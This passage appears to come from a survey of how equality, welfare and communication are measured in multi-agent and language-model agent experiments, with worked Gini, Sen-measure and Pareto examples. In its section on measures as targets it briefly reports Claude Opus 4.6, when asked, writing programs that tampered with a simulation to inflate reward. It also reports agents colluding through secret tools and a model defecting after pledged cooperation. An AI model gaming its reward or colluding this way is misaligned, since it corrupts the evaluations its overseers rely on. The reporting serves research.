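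Wei and colleagues also varied the two preferences separately. A stronger preference for fairness made both rewards and labour more equal but left total cleaning about the same. Stronger altruism increased cleaning, but when agents cared almost only about the other's reward, both kinds of equality dropped sharply. A rule may therefore make a group fairer without making it more productive, and a study must measure the amount of work as well as M to detect this.

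In a fishery, agents cooperate by holding back, so there is no cooperative action to count. The nearest equivalent is to count overuse separately for each role, which is most useful under rules that give agents different positions, such as leader and follower. Borah's individual measure can be used for this because it compares each agent's catch with an equal share of the sustainable total. Suppose a leader takes 30 tons from a full lake every month and four followers take 5 each. One catch in five exceeds the equal share of 10, so the overuse rate is 20%. It is also 20% in a group whose five members take turns to catch 30 tons. Counted by role, the rate in the first group is 100% for the leader and 0% for the followers, while in the second it is 20% for everyone. E would also distinguish the two groups over five months (0.6 against 1), but it would not show which role caught more.

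### Equality among the poor

E measures only shares of the total, so it can be close to 1 when everyone has almost nothing. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) found this problem when comparing ways to divide a shared resource in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. They simulated 50 agents on a network, each with a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools around them, the pools grow, and a rule divides the proceeds. Agents tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and an agent whose stock falls too low can no longer contribute.

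When the rule divided each pool equally, free-riders did better than contributors, cooperation died out, and average holdings fell almost to zero. Yet E was close to 1 on three of the four types of network. Dividing each pool in proportion to contributions kept about half of the agents cooperating, but E was only about 0.35. An agent that ran out of resources could not contribute, so it received nothing and stayed poor. A learned policy achieved almost full cooperation, with an E of about 0.7, in 200-step tests on networks where a few agents have many neighbours. E alone would therefore rank equal division above the other two rules, even though it left agents with almost nothing on average.

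On the fourth type of network, where links are random, equal division also left the agents with almost nothing on average, but E was close to 0 because a few agents held whatever remained. Groups that were about equally poor therefore scored at opposite ends of the scale. When a group has almost nothing left, E mostly reflects how that small remainder is distributed.

Wei and colleagues' other game, a variant of the apple-picking game Harvest, gives a milder example. The selfish pair had the highest equality of the four kinds of agent, at 0.99, but it stripped the orchard. It collected about a third less than the pair that combined altruism and fairness, which had an equality of 0.96. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences in equality mean little. Equality was at least 0.88 for all four kinds of agent, whether or not the orchard survived.

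### The V-shaped relation between equality and welfare

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, show that in a simple game this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. They had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs stated as penalties. For the analysis of fairness they converted the penalties to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, two cooperators get 0.8 each per round and two defectors 0.4 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Some possible games, with the scores they produce:

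| What happens in the ten rounds | Returns | Total | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 4 and 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| One exploits the other throughout | 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| One exploits the other for five rounds, both cooperate for five | 9 and 4 | 13 | 0.81 |
| Both always cooperate | 8 and 8 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Each exploits the other for five rounds | 5 and 5 | 10 | 1.00 |

Two players who make the same move get the same payoff, so their payoffs can differ only in a round where one defects and the other cooperates. Over a whole game, the gap in their payoffs equals the number of times the first player exploited the second minus the number of times the second exploited the first. Han and colleagues checked this against all 12,000 pairs in their data and found no exceptions. Their plot of equality against welfare was V-shaped. Equality was high among pairs who mostly defected and did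 badly, lower among pairs in between, and close to 1 again among pairs who mostly cooperated and did well.

The six-player public goods round follows the same pattern. As the number of contributors rises from none to six, the total rises steadily from 60 to 90 tokens, while E falls from 1 to 0.80 at three contributors and then returns to 1. A rule that gets half of a defecting group to contribute will therefore raise welfare but lower equality, which is unchanged only if everyone contributes. So a fall in E may mean that cooperation has begun to spread.

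Han and colleagues also warn against treating a small gap as evidence that a model prefers fair outcomes. In their data, 31.9% of pairs had no gap, which could result from mutual cooperation, mutual defection or taking turns to exploit each other. Changing the size of all payoffs altered how often the models cooperated but had no detectable effect on the gap. To test whether agents prefer fair outcomes, an experimenter needs a game where choosing an equal division over an unequal one lowers their own payoff by a known amount.

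### Zero totals, negative returns and the lowest possible score

The formula divides by the total return, so E is undefined when the group earned nothing. Oin and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which gives a group with no resources a G of 0 and an E of 1. Another option is to leave such runs out. If five runs out of ten end with nothing and the other five have an E of 0.7, the average is 0.85 with the constant and 0.70 without the failed runs. Collapse therefore raises the average if the constant is used, and goes unreported if the failed runs are left out. Reporting the number of failed runs beside the average avoids both problems.

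Negative returns cause worse trouble. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, an agent can fine another, which costs the target 50 and the agent itself 1, while an apple is worth only 1. Suppose four agents collect 40 apples each and one of them repeatedly fines another:

| Fines | Target's return | Group total | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −10 | 109 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −60 | 58 | −0.30 |
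| 3 | −110 | 7 | −15.2 |
| 4 | −160 | −44 | 4.43 |

With the second fine, E drops below zero. With the fourth, the total turns negative and E rises to 4.43, well above the score for perfect equality. Wei and colleagues saw negative returns in practice when they used the same fines in Cleanup. Every kind of agent had them early in training, when the agents still acted largely at random and often fined each other. Values of E from that stage have no meaning, and even the 0.65 in the second row is suspect, because the Gini coefficient is meant for values of zero or more.

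A researcher can remove the negative numbers by adding the same amount to every return, but this changes G because the total rises while the gaps between returns stay the same. Multiplying every return by ten leaves G unchanged because the gaps and the total grow in proportion. In the third game of the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, the returns on Han and colleagues' scale are 9 and 4, which give an E of 0.81. The original penalties for the same ten rounds are 10 and 60, which give an E of 0.64. Both figures are correct, but E can't be compared meaningfully between studies that place zero at different points.

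The lowest possible E also depends on group size. If one agent has everything, G is (N − 1)/N and E is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and 0.2 for five. An E of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for a pair but a middling one for a group of five. Wei and colleagues correct for this by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, so their scale runs from 0 to 1 for any group. Their version gives lower scores for the same returns, with B falling from 0.74 to 0.65 and C from 0.53 to 0.38. The correction is sensible, but values from the two versions should not appear in the same table without conversion.

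### Which returns, and whose

Researchers can calculate E for each round, for the whole run, or for what agents hold at a given moment, as Oin and colleagues do. If four agents take turns collecting everything, E is 0.25 in every round and 1 for the run. Gaps in different rounds can cancel out, so E for the whole run is never lower than the average of the rounds, weighted by how much the group earned in each. The whole-run version suits agents that can store what they earn. If agents must eat every round, three of the four may die before their turn, so the per-round version is more informative.

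Cumulative returns also obscure the effect of a rule that starts partway through. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four language-model agents played 20 games of a text version of Cleanup and were offered secret tools that two agents could share. One tool, introduced at game 5, was a private message channel, and the other, introduced at game 10, gave the pair strategic hints. Final equality of cumulative scores was 0.937 without tools, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hints.

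The channel seems to have reduced equality more than the hints did, but it was also available for more games. If the two allies earn the same as each other and so do the two outsiders, E equals 1.5 minus the allies' share of all rewards, which makes that share 83% with the channel and 71% with the hints. If every game also yielded the same total and both sides earned equally until the tool arrived, the allies' share after that point was about 94% with the channel and 93% with the hints. On these rough assumptions, nearly the whole difference comes from when each tool was introduced. Zeng and Rudzicz also tested a bluffing card game, in which both tools arrived at game 20 of 50. Equality there was 0.741 without tools, 0.595 with the channel and 0.694 with the hints, which is better evidence that the channel does more harm.

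The choice of which agents to count matters as much as the choice of period. When agents can starve or be expelled, the researcher must decide whether they still count. If the two poorest of C's four members die and are dropped from the calculation, the remaining two have 30 each, which gives a total of 60, an E of 1 and a minimum of 30. C then ranks first or joint first on every measure because its poorest members are no longer counted. Woodgate and colleagues remove dead agents from the grid and do not specify whether the Gini coefficient still includes them. Counting every agent that started the run, with whatever it had earned by the time it left, prevents a regime's equity score from rising because poor agents were removed. Single scores that combine E with welfare also have this problem, along with the others.

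Some papers, including Faulkner and colleagues' study of elected leaders, report E as "Gini" or "Gini index". A reader who trusts the label would mistake the most equal group for the least equal. Readers can sometimes detect the mislabelling from the value. With five agents and no negative returns, the standard Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8, so a "Gini" of 0.9 must be E unless the researchers divided by N − 1 instead of N.

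## Combining welfare and equity in one score

Welfare and equity measures often favour different rule regimes, and anyone who has to pick one regime needs a way to weigh them. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the returns of all members into a single number and so puts any two outcomes in order. Here are four common ones, applied to the societies from the previous section, whose members have returns of 5, 5, 5 and 5 (A), 25, 8, 8 and 8 (B), and 30, 30, 1 and 1 (C):

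| Function | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 20 | 49 | 62 | C, B, A |
| Minimum return | 5 | 8 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Product of returns (Nash welfare) | 625 | 12,800 | 900 | B, C, A |
| Total × E (Sen's measure) | 20 | 36.3 | 33.0 | B, C, A |

Society A never ranks first, because everyone in B has more than anyone in A and all four functions rise when every member gains. C ranks first, second or last depending on the formula. More data about the three societies would not settle where C belongs, because the functions differ in how much weight they give a rich member's gain relative to a poor member's, and that is a value judgement.

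### The case for each function

Defenders of the sum argue that it is impartial, and the economist John Harsanyi supported this with a thought experiment. Someone who had an equal chance of becoming any of the four members and wanted the highest expected return would choose C, where the average is 15.5, over B, where it is 12.25. Rawls imagined a similar choice but held that people would choose B, because they would make sure the worst position was tolerable rather than gamble with their whole prospects in life.

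Harsanyi's argument, however, is about utility, and an extra token or ton of fish may add less utility for an agent that already has plenty. If utility grows with the square root of the return, the summed utilities are 8.9 for A, 13.5 for B and 13.0 for C. Someone who ranks outcomes by summed utility can therefore also put B first, and the disagreement is then about how returns translate into utility.

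The product of returns is called Nash welfare after John Nash, whose theory of bargaining maximises the product of the parties' gains. Doubling any member's return doubles the product, so one extra unit for someone with 1 counts as much as 30 extra units for someone with 30. Its defenders value this attention to proportional gains. They also point out that the ranking of outcomes stays the same if one agent's rewards are recorded in different units, which helps when rewards are hard to compare between agents. The product works poorly when returns are zero or negative, because one member with nothing reduces it to zero however well the rest do, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number.

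The scores also respond differently to a small transfer. If B's richest member gives 4 units to one of the others, the returns become 21, 12, 8 and 8. The sum stays at 49, and the minimum stays at 8 because two members still have 8. The product rises from 12,800 to 16,128, and total × E rises from 36.25 to 38.25.

### Sen's measure

The last function in the table comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed it for comparing national incomes. *Real National Income* (Sen, 1976) multiplies income per head by one minus the Gini coefficient. For groups of equal size, this gives the same ranking as total × E.

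Sen recommended the measure as intuitive and usable. Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, found that defence unpersuasive and offered another. They define a person's relative deprivation as the sum of the amounts by which others are ahead, divided by the size of the group. The Gini coefficient then equals the group's total relative deprivation divided by its total income, and so

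total × E = total − total relative deprivation

In B, three members are each 17 behind the richest, so each has a deprivation of 17/4, or 4.25. Their deprivations add up to 12.75, and subtracting this from 49 gives 36.25. On this reading, Sen's measure suits anyone who thinks being behind others is a harm in itself.

The formula can also be interpreted without envy. If two members of B are drawn at random, with the same one allowed twice, the smaller of their two returns is 25 only when both draws land on the richest member, which happens once in 16 times, and is 8 otherwise. The average is 9.06, and four times that is again 36.25. A single draw would give the ordinary average, and a very large number of draws would nearly always include the poorest member. Sen's measure uses two draws, so it lies between the sum and the minimum, and is much closer to the sum in number of draws.

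This explains a result that Stark and Budzinski call surprising. A small gain for any member raises Sen's measure, even if it goes to the richest member and makes the group less equal. One more unit for B's richest member adds 1 to the total and 0.75 to total deprivation, for a net gain of 0.25. If a regime enriches only its richest member, E therefore falls and total × E rises.

Multiplying by the total also fixes two problems with E. Groups that are equally poor, such as those of Oin and colleagues under equal division, score close to zero instead of close to 1. The measure also still works when returns are negative, because the subtraction above involves no division. When one agent repeatedly fined another in the earlier example, E fell to −15.2 and then jumped to 4.43, whereas Total × E falls by 88.75 with every fine, from 160 at the start to −195 after the fourth.

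### A tax planner trained on equality times productivity

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2021) uses a measure similar to Sen's as a training target. In its simulated economy, four or ten reinforcement-learning agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares. The game is not quite a social dilemma, but the planner still faces a conflict, because higher taxes both make incomes more equal and discourage work.

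The researchers trained planners for two social welfare functions. One was equality times productivity (the total number of coins). The other was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, which rise with coins and fall with labour, with more weight given to poorer agents. They compared the results with those under no taxes, a version of the US federal tax schedule, and a formula by economist Emmanuel Saez that gives the best tax rates for a simple economy in which everyone makes one decision.

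With four agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on the weighted sum. With ten agents, the margins were 8.6% and 2%. The ranking of the other taxes depended on the score used. The Saez tax always beat the federal schedule on the weighted sum, but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. In that larger group, the planner also set different policies for the two scores, with lower taxes overall when it optimized equality times productivity.

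In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned policy raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. The score is the product of the two, so it rose by 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). It would have risen just as much if either equality or productivity had gone up by 31% and the other had stayed the same. Anyone who uses this score therefore accepts that a given percentage change in equality counts as much as the same percentage change in productivity.

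Like Wei and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues rescaled equality to correct for group size, which also changes the value judgement in the score. Their score equals the total minus the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents divided by N − 1, where Sen's measure divides by N. An extra coin for the richest agent therefore adds as much to the deduction as to the total, so a planner maximising this score gains nothing from what the top earner keeps. If B's richest member went from 25 to 100, Sen's measure would rise from 36.25 to 55, while the rescaled score would stay at 32. The rescaling can also change how societies rank. A group with returns of 34, 34, 1 and 1 scores 37 on Sen's measure, slightly above B, but only 26 on the rescaled one, well below B.

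Later studies used a language model as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the planner sets seven tax brackets for 100 workers simulated with Llama-3.1-8B, with the Saez and federal taxes as baselines. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez tax, by raising equality without substantially reducing productivity.

### Twenty language models as allocators

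*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of the same form to test language models. The model being tested, called the allocator, receives a series of mathematics or fact-finding questions and assigns each to one of 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. A correct answer earns 1, and every answer costs an amount proportional to its length. After a wrong answer, the allocator reassigns the question, up to a limit. The researchers built 63 series of 50 questions each, grouping the questions so that the same recipients tend to do well throughout a series. To get the most correct answers for the money, an allocator must therefore keep choosing the same few recipients.

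The benchmark treats a task as an opportunity rather than a burden like cleaning, so equality is E calculated from the number of tasks each recipient gets. Efficiency is the return on investment, meaning the total earned divided by the total cost, and the score is E times that. The allocator sees both figures as they develop. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models of 2025 and four simple rules:

| Allocator | E of tasks | Return on investment | Score |
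|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: from the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 (fifth) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (last) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: from the better half of recipients | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

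Multiplying the two measures does not guarantee that an allocator will score poorly if it pursues one goal at the complete expense of the other, although the researchers chose multiplication for that purpose. Among their own baselines, the rule based almost entirely on returns has an E of 0.25, lower than any model's, and still outscores all 20 models. Return on investment has no ceiling, so a large enough value makes up for severe inequality. The rule that spreads tasks evenly also beats every model, and random choice beats 15 of them.

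The ranking also depends on the order of averaging and multiplying. The published scores do not equal the product of the two published averages, probably because the researchers calculated a score for each series of questions and then averaged those scores. Multiplying the averages instead gives Claude-Sonnet-4 a score of 33.8 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 32.0, which moves Claude-Sonnet-4 from fifth to first among the models. It also puts four models ahead of the rule that follows returns.

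Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models put output before equality. All 20 distributed tasks less evenly than random choice, but none achieved even 60% of the return on investment of the rule designed to maximise it, so they gave up a good deal of equality for modest gains. The researchers attribute this partly to the public ratings of recipients that each allocator started with. Several highly regarded models kept trusting those ratings over the results they were seeing. The score is weak evidence of a model's values, because a model that tried to maximise output and did it badly would get the same figures as one that cared about both goals.

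The instructions also affected the results. When DeepSeek-V3 was limited to one sentence of reasoning per decision, its E fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return on investment rose. Threatening allocators with penalties for inequality raised E by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested this way. It also reduced return on investment by 6.26 and increased the score by 1.52. Appeals to fairness as a value had a weaker effect.

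### A learned allocator for human players

A planner can also raise equality without targeting it. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), four people share a pool of up to 200 units. Each round, an allocator divides some of the pool among the players, and each player chooses how much of their allocation to return and keeps the rest. The returned amount grows by 40% before it rejoins the pool. The players' total earnings, which the researchers call surplus, are highest if players return enough to sustain the pool.

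The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people play. They then used these networks as virtual players to train an allocator by reinforcement learning, with total surplus as its only reward. Finally, they tested the allocator on new human players. In the first experiment, 160 groups played over 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four allocators.

Equal division let free-riders live off the others, and the pool usually collapsed. Dividing in proportion to what players had returned the round before produced more surplus, but anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, and none of those still had all four players taking part. The learned allocator produced about 150% more surplus than proportional division, and its E was nearly 0.8, compared with slightly over 0.6 for proportional division. Equal division and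 a half-and-half mixture had the highest E, about 0.9, because their players were all similarly poor.

Among the learned allocator's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with more surplus were more equal (a correlation of −0.5 between surplus and the Gini coefficient). Under proportional division, games with more surplus were less equal (0.69). The difference seems to come from how the learned allocator treats defectors. It typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that brought them back into the game. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

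Koster and colleagues turned the second habit into a rule they could explain to players. The rule mixes equal and proportional division, with a weight of (pool/200)²² on equal division. That weight is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180, so the division is almost purely proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. In a second experiment, the rule matched the learned allocator's surplus and produced higher equality.

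The researchers then retrained the allocator on virtual players based on the larger body of data and tested it and the rule in 80 groups each. The retrained allocator achieved more surplus but less equality than the rule. Greater equality therefore came with lower surplus, which had not been the case in the comparison with proportional division. Players clearly preferred the rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. Surplus and E do not measure perceived fairness or ease of understanding.

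### Measures as information and as targets

In these experiments, the planner's reward was a fixed formula. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* tests the effect of only showing a system the other measures. Its author, Víctor Gallego, had a language model write a program to control ten agents in Gathering or Cleanup, then revise it three times, each time after a trial. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received the group's total reward per step, E, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The instructions in both conditions were to achieve the highest reward per agent, so the additional measures served only as information.

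| Game and model | Reward per step, reward shown alone | Reward per step, all measures shown | E, reward shown alone | E, all measures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

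Gallego attributes the larger gains in Cleanup to an ambiguity in the reward. A poor result can mean that too few agents clean, so the apples stop growing, or that too many do, so few are left to harvest and cleaning loses more reward than it produces. The two problems can produce the same average reward but need opposite corrections. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much. The programs fit this explanation. In one written from reward alone, only four of the ten agents could ever clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. When the model had all the measures, its program assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. Gathering has no such ambiguity, and the additional measures made little difference to reward there.

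The evidence is suggestive, but each condition had only three independent runs, and the ranges overlap. Gemini's reward per step in Cleanup ran from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with all the measures. The experiment also does not separate the effects of the individual measures. Total reward per step is the average reward per agent multiplied by a constant, so it gave the model no new information, and any benefit must have come from the other three measures or from the written definitions.

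A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, does make the measures into targets. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the model that writes the policies, and kept each change that improved the chosen target. For Cleanup, the target was either the total reward or the return of the worst-off agent, with two runs for each combination of target and model. The last column below, reward per step times E, comes from multiplying the averages:

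| Policy-writing model | Target | Reward per step | E | Lowest return | Reward per step × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 | 3.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 | 2.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 | 2.34 |

With Gemini, aiming for the highest total left the average agent with 320 and the worst-off agent with a loss of 211. Aiming for the highest minimum instead reduced the total by about 1% and raised the worst-off agent's result to 290. With Sonnet, the same change reduced the total by 18%, so which target was better depends on whether outcomes are scored by the sum or the minimum. Sen's measure is higher with the minimum target in both cases.

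All four runs that aimed for the minimum produced explicit rules for sharing the cleaning. In three, agents took turns on a schedule, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and collecting together. The four runs that aimed for the total instead had some agents clean permanently. In Gathering, where no agent has to do work that earns no reward, aiming for the total alone gave an E above 0.94. One program controls every agent in these experiments, so no agent can refuse its turn. The results show which division of labour scores well under each function, but not whether self-interested agents would accept it.

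Both approaches are vulnerable to a policy that interferes with the measurement. In the first study, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it wrote programs that altered the simulation, for instance by moving an agent straight onto apples or removing all waste at every step. These attacks multiplied the cheating agent's reward by up to 59 and improved the social measures. A target can also fail without cheating. In the follow-up, one run of a rival method that revised only the prompt and aimed for the minimum ended with all agents cleaning and none eating, which gave a perfect E of 1.00 but a reward of −2.87 per step.

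### One score, a table or a frontier

Scores with more parts involve more hidden choices. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated a language model that sends persuasive messages to a network of 80 simple agents to make them cooperate. Their score multiplies the cooperation rate by three other quantities, each between 0 and 1: autonomy, integrity (how far the messages leave agents' beliefs undistorted) and fairness between well-connected and poorly connected agents. They argue for multiplying because high cooperation should not compensate for manipulation, as it could in a sum. The Stability Score, which some studies of written constitutions use, adds its parts.

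| Regime | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Fairness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on messages | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |
| Forbidden content filtered out | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Filter plus a penalty for pressure | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |

The score ranks the regimes in the reverse of their order by cooperation. But autonomy in this simulation is 1 minus 0.18 times the average pressure on agents, and the researchers chose the 0.18. If it were 0.09, the filter alone would score 0.749 and overtake the filter with the penalty, at 0.747. The unrestricted regime would still come last, at 0.694, so its rank is less sensitive to this choice. The fairness result also depends on how fairness is defined. The regime with the best fairness score had the most unequal exposure to the messages by the Gini coefficient (0.254,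 against 0.198 with no restrictions), because exposure there was so low that small gaps made up a larger share of it.

A Pareto frontier compares outcomes without fixing an exchange rate between measures. It consists of the outcomes for which no available alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Among the 20 models and four rules that Shi and colleagues tested, seven allocators are on the frontier for equality and return on investment: the two rules that pursue a single goal and the five models with the highest scores. Each of the other 15 models does worse on both measures than some other allocator. GPT-5-High, for example, does worse on both than DeepSeek-V3-0324, so anyone who values both has reason to prefer DeepSeek, whatever weights they use. For these 15 models, the frontier therefore supports a firmer conclusion than the score does. It does not rank the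 seven allocators on it, whose E ranges from 0.25 to 0.96, and choosing among them requires deciding how much weight to give equality.

Tiny differences can also determine which models are on the frontier. Hunyuan-TurboS is on it only because its return on investment (69.46) is slightly higher than Claude-Sonnet-4's (68.93), and another set of questions could easily reverse that order.

Choosing which measures to plot is a value judgement too. On total and E, societies A, B and C are all on the frontier, since A is the most equal and C the richest. On total and minimum, A is no longer on the frontier, because B is better on both. Adding measures can only make it harder to eliminate a regime, and with total, minimum and E, all three societies remain. Choosing the measures for a table involves the same judgement, but a table shows the figures, so readers can see that A is on the frontier because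 everyone has 5. If researchers publish every agent's return from every run, readers can also apply any welfare function they find convincing, including ones the researchers did not consider.

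## Measuring communication: volume, content, position and influence

Two groups can earn the same returns even if one bargains every month and the other settles into a habit without exchanging any messages. Researchers can tell them apart from their transcripts. Some measures of communication only require counting the messages in a transcript, while others require a new experiment in which researchers replay a decision with a different message to see whether the original had any effect.

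### How much the agents talk

The usual measures of volume are the number of messages, their length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the communication share:

communication share = messages / all actions, including messages

The share is most informative when agents must give up another action to send a message. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a grid to gather materials for two building projects. In each of 40 turns, an agent can take one action, such as gathering, depositing, attacking or sending a message. After every tenth turn, the simulation removes the agent that has deposited the least. If no other agent dies, the group has 180 actions in a run (ten turns each with six, five, four and three agents). At a communication share of 62.2%, 112 of these are messages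 and 68 remain for everything else. At 0.9%, the share Kumar and colleagues report for a constitution evolved by automated search, 178 remain. A lower share does not guarantee that more work gets done, because agents see only the squares around them and a message about where to find gems could save the others several turns of searching.

In most other experiments, agents give up nothing to send a message. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 24 games, and in the versions with free conversation, each round has a message step followed by a move step. An agent that uses both has a communication share of 50% whatever it writes, so the share reflects only the design of the experiment. In the fishery of Faulkner and colleagues, the discussion in each cycle stops after 50 responses. If eight agents use all 50, messages make up 86% of the group's responses and catches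 combined. If 20 agents use all 50, the figure falls to 71%, although the group has sent the same number of messages.

Where talk is free, messages or tokens per round are therefore better measures than the share. Researchers should also report any cap on messages, because all groups that reach it have the same message count. Message counts can differ even when token counts are equal, since one speech of 300 tokens is as long as thirty remarks of ten. Neither count measures how much the other agents read. The prompts of Kumar and colleagues include at most 25 messages of conversation history, so in a run with 112 messages, most are out of view by the end.

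### What the messages are about

Message counts do not distinguish a threat from a thank-you, so researchers sort messages into types, which they call coding. M3-Bench gives each message exactly one of 15 labels, including proposals to cooperate, promises, conditional offers, threats, appeals to norms, information sharing and deception. One label per message keeps the totals simple but loses information. For example, "I'll give 10 if you all do, and I'll punish anyone who doesn't" is both a conditional offer and a threat, but the coder can record only one.

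Because coders have to make such choices, a study needs to check that different coders choose alike. The standard statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each label 80% of messages as proposals and 20% as threats would agree on 68% of messages (0.8² + 0.2²) even if they assigned the labels at random. An observed agreement of 84% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The two people who tested the M3-Bench categories reached a kappa of 0.82.

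That figure shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but in the benchmark a language model assigns the labels. To check those labels, Xie and colleagues had three experts annotate 200 episodes. They describe the agreement between model and experts as strong, with most disagreements over borderline categories. A model also scores the reasons that agents give for their moves. This judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was one of the 11 models tested, but the main findings held when another model rescored part of the data.

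M3-Bench gives each player three separate scores. Behaviour covers moves and payoffs, and reasoning covers the explanations an agent writes for its moves. Communication covers the types of message it sends, whether good results follow them, and whether its moves match its words. These are some of the scores for the public goods game, out of 100:

| Player | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
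|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 90 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 88 | 90 |
| GPT-5 pro | 91 | 93 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89 | 90 | 71 |
| People (50 participants) | 83 | 80 | 90 |

GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Xie and colleagues found that such models also reasoned well but communicated poorly across the benchmark as a whole. In this game, however, the two models' behaviour scores were almost as high as those of the better communicators. People communicated as well as the best model but had the lowest behaviour score. A communication score is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of the outcome.

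Negotiations can also go smoothly but produce poor deals. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examines 160 negotiations between language-model agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The agents almost always reached agreement but lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed the issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. These negotiations would have looked successful if measured only by the number of agreements or friendly messages.

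The choice of what to code matters too. In one episode that Xie and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2-Thinking plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.1, and both models know which round is the last. Kimi cooperates for nine rounds and then defects:

| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Self-interest in reasoning | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
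| 4–9 | 93 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi's commitments became weaker before the defection, but the tone of its messages hardly changed, so coding for tone alone would have given little warning. One episode is not enough to estimate how often this happens. The reasoning score is based on what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its decision.

### Who is at the centre of the conversation

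Some researchers look at who refers to whom instead of what the messages contain. Faulkner and colleagues draw a network in which each agent is a point. Whenever one agent mentions another by name or nominates it to speak next, the link from the first to the second gains a weight of 1. They then calculate three kinds of centrality.

For example, in a discussion among four agents, Ann refers to Ben 8 times and to Cal twice. Ben refers to Ann 6 times. Cal refers to Dee 16 times and to Ann twice, and Dee refers to Ann 3 times.

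| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cal | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Dee | 16 | 2 | 0.50 |

Degree is the number of references an agent receives. Dee has the highest, though all 16 of its references come from Cal.

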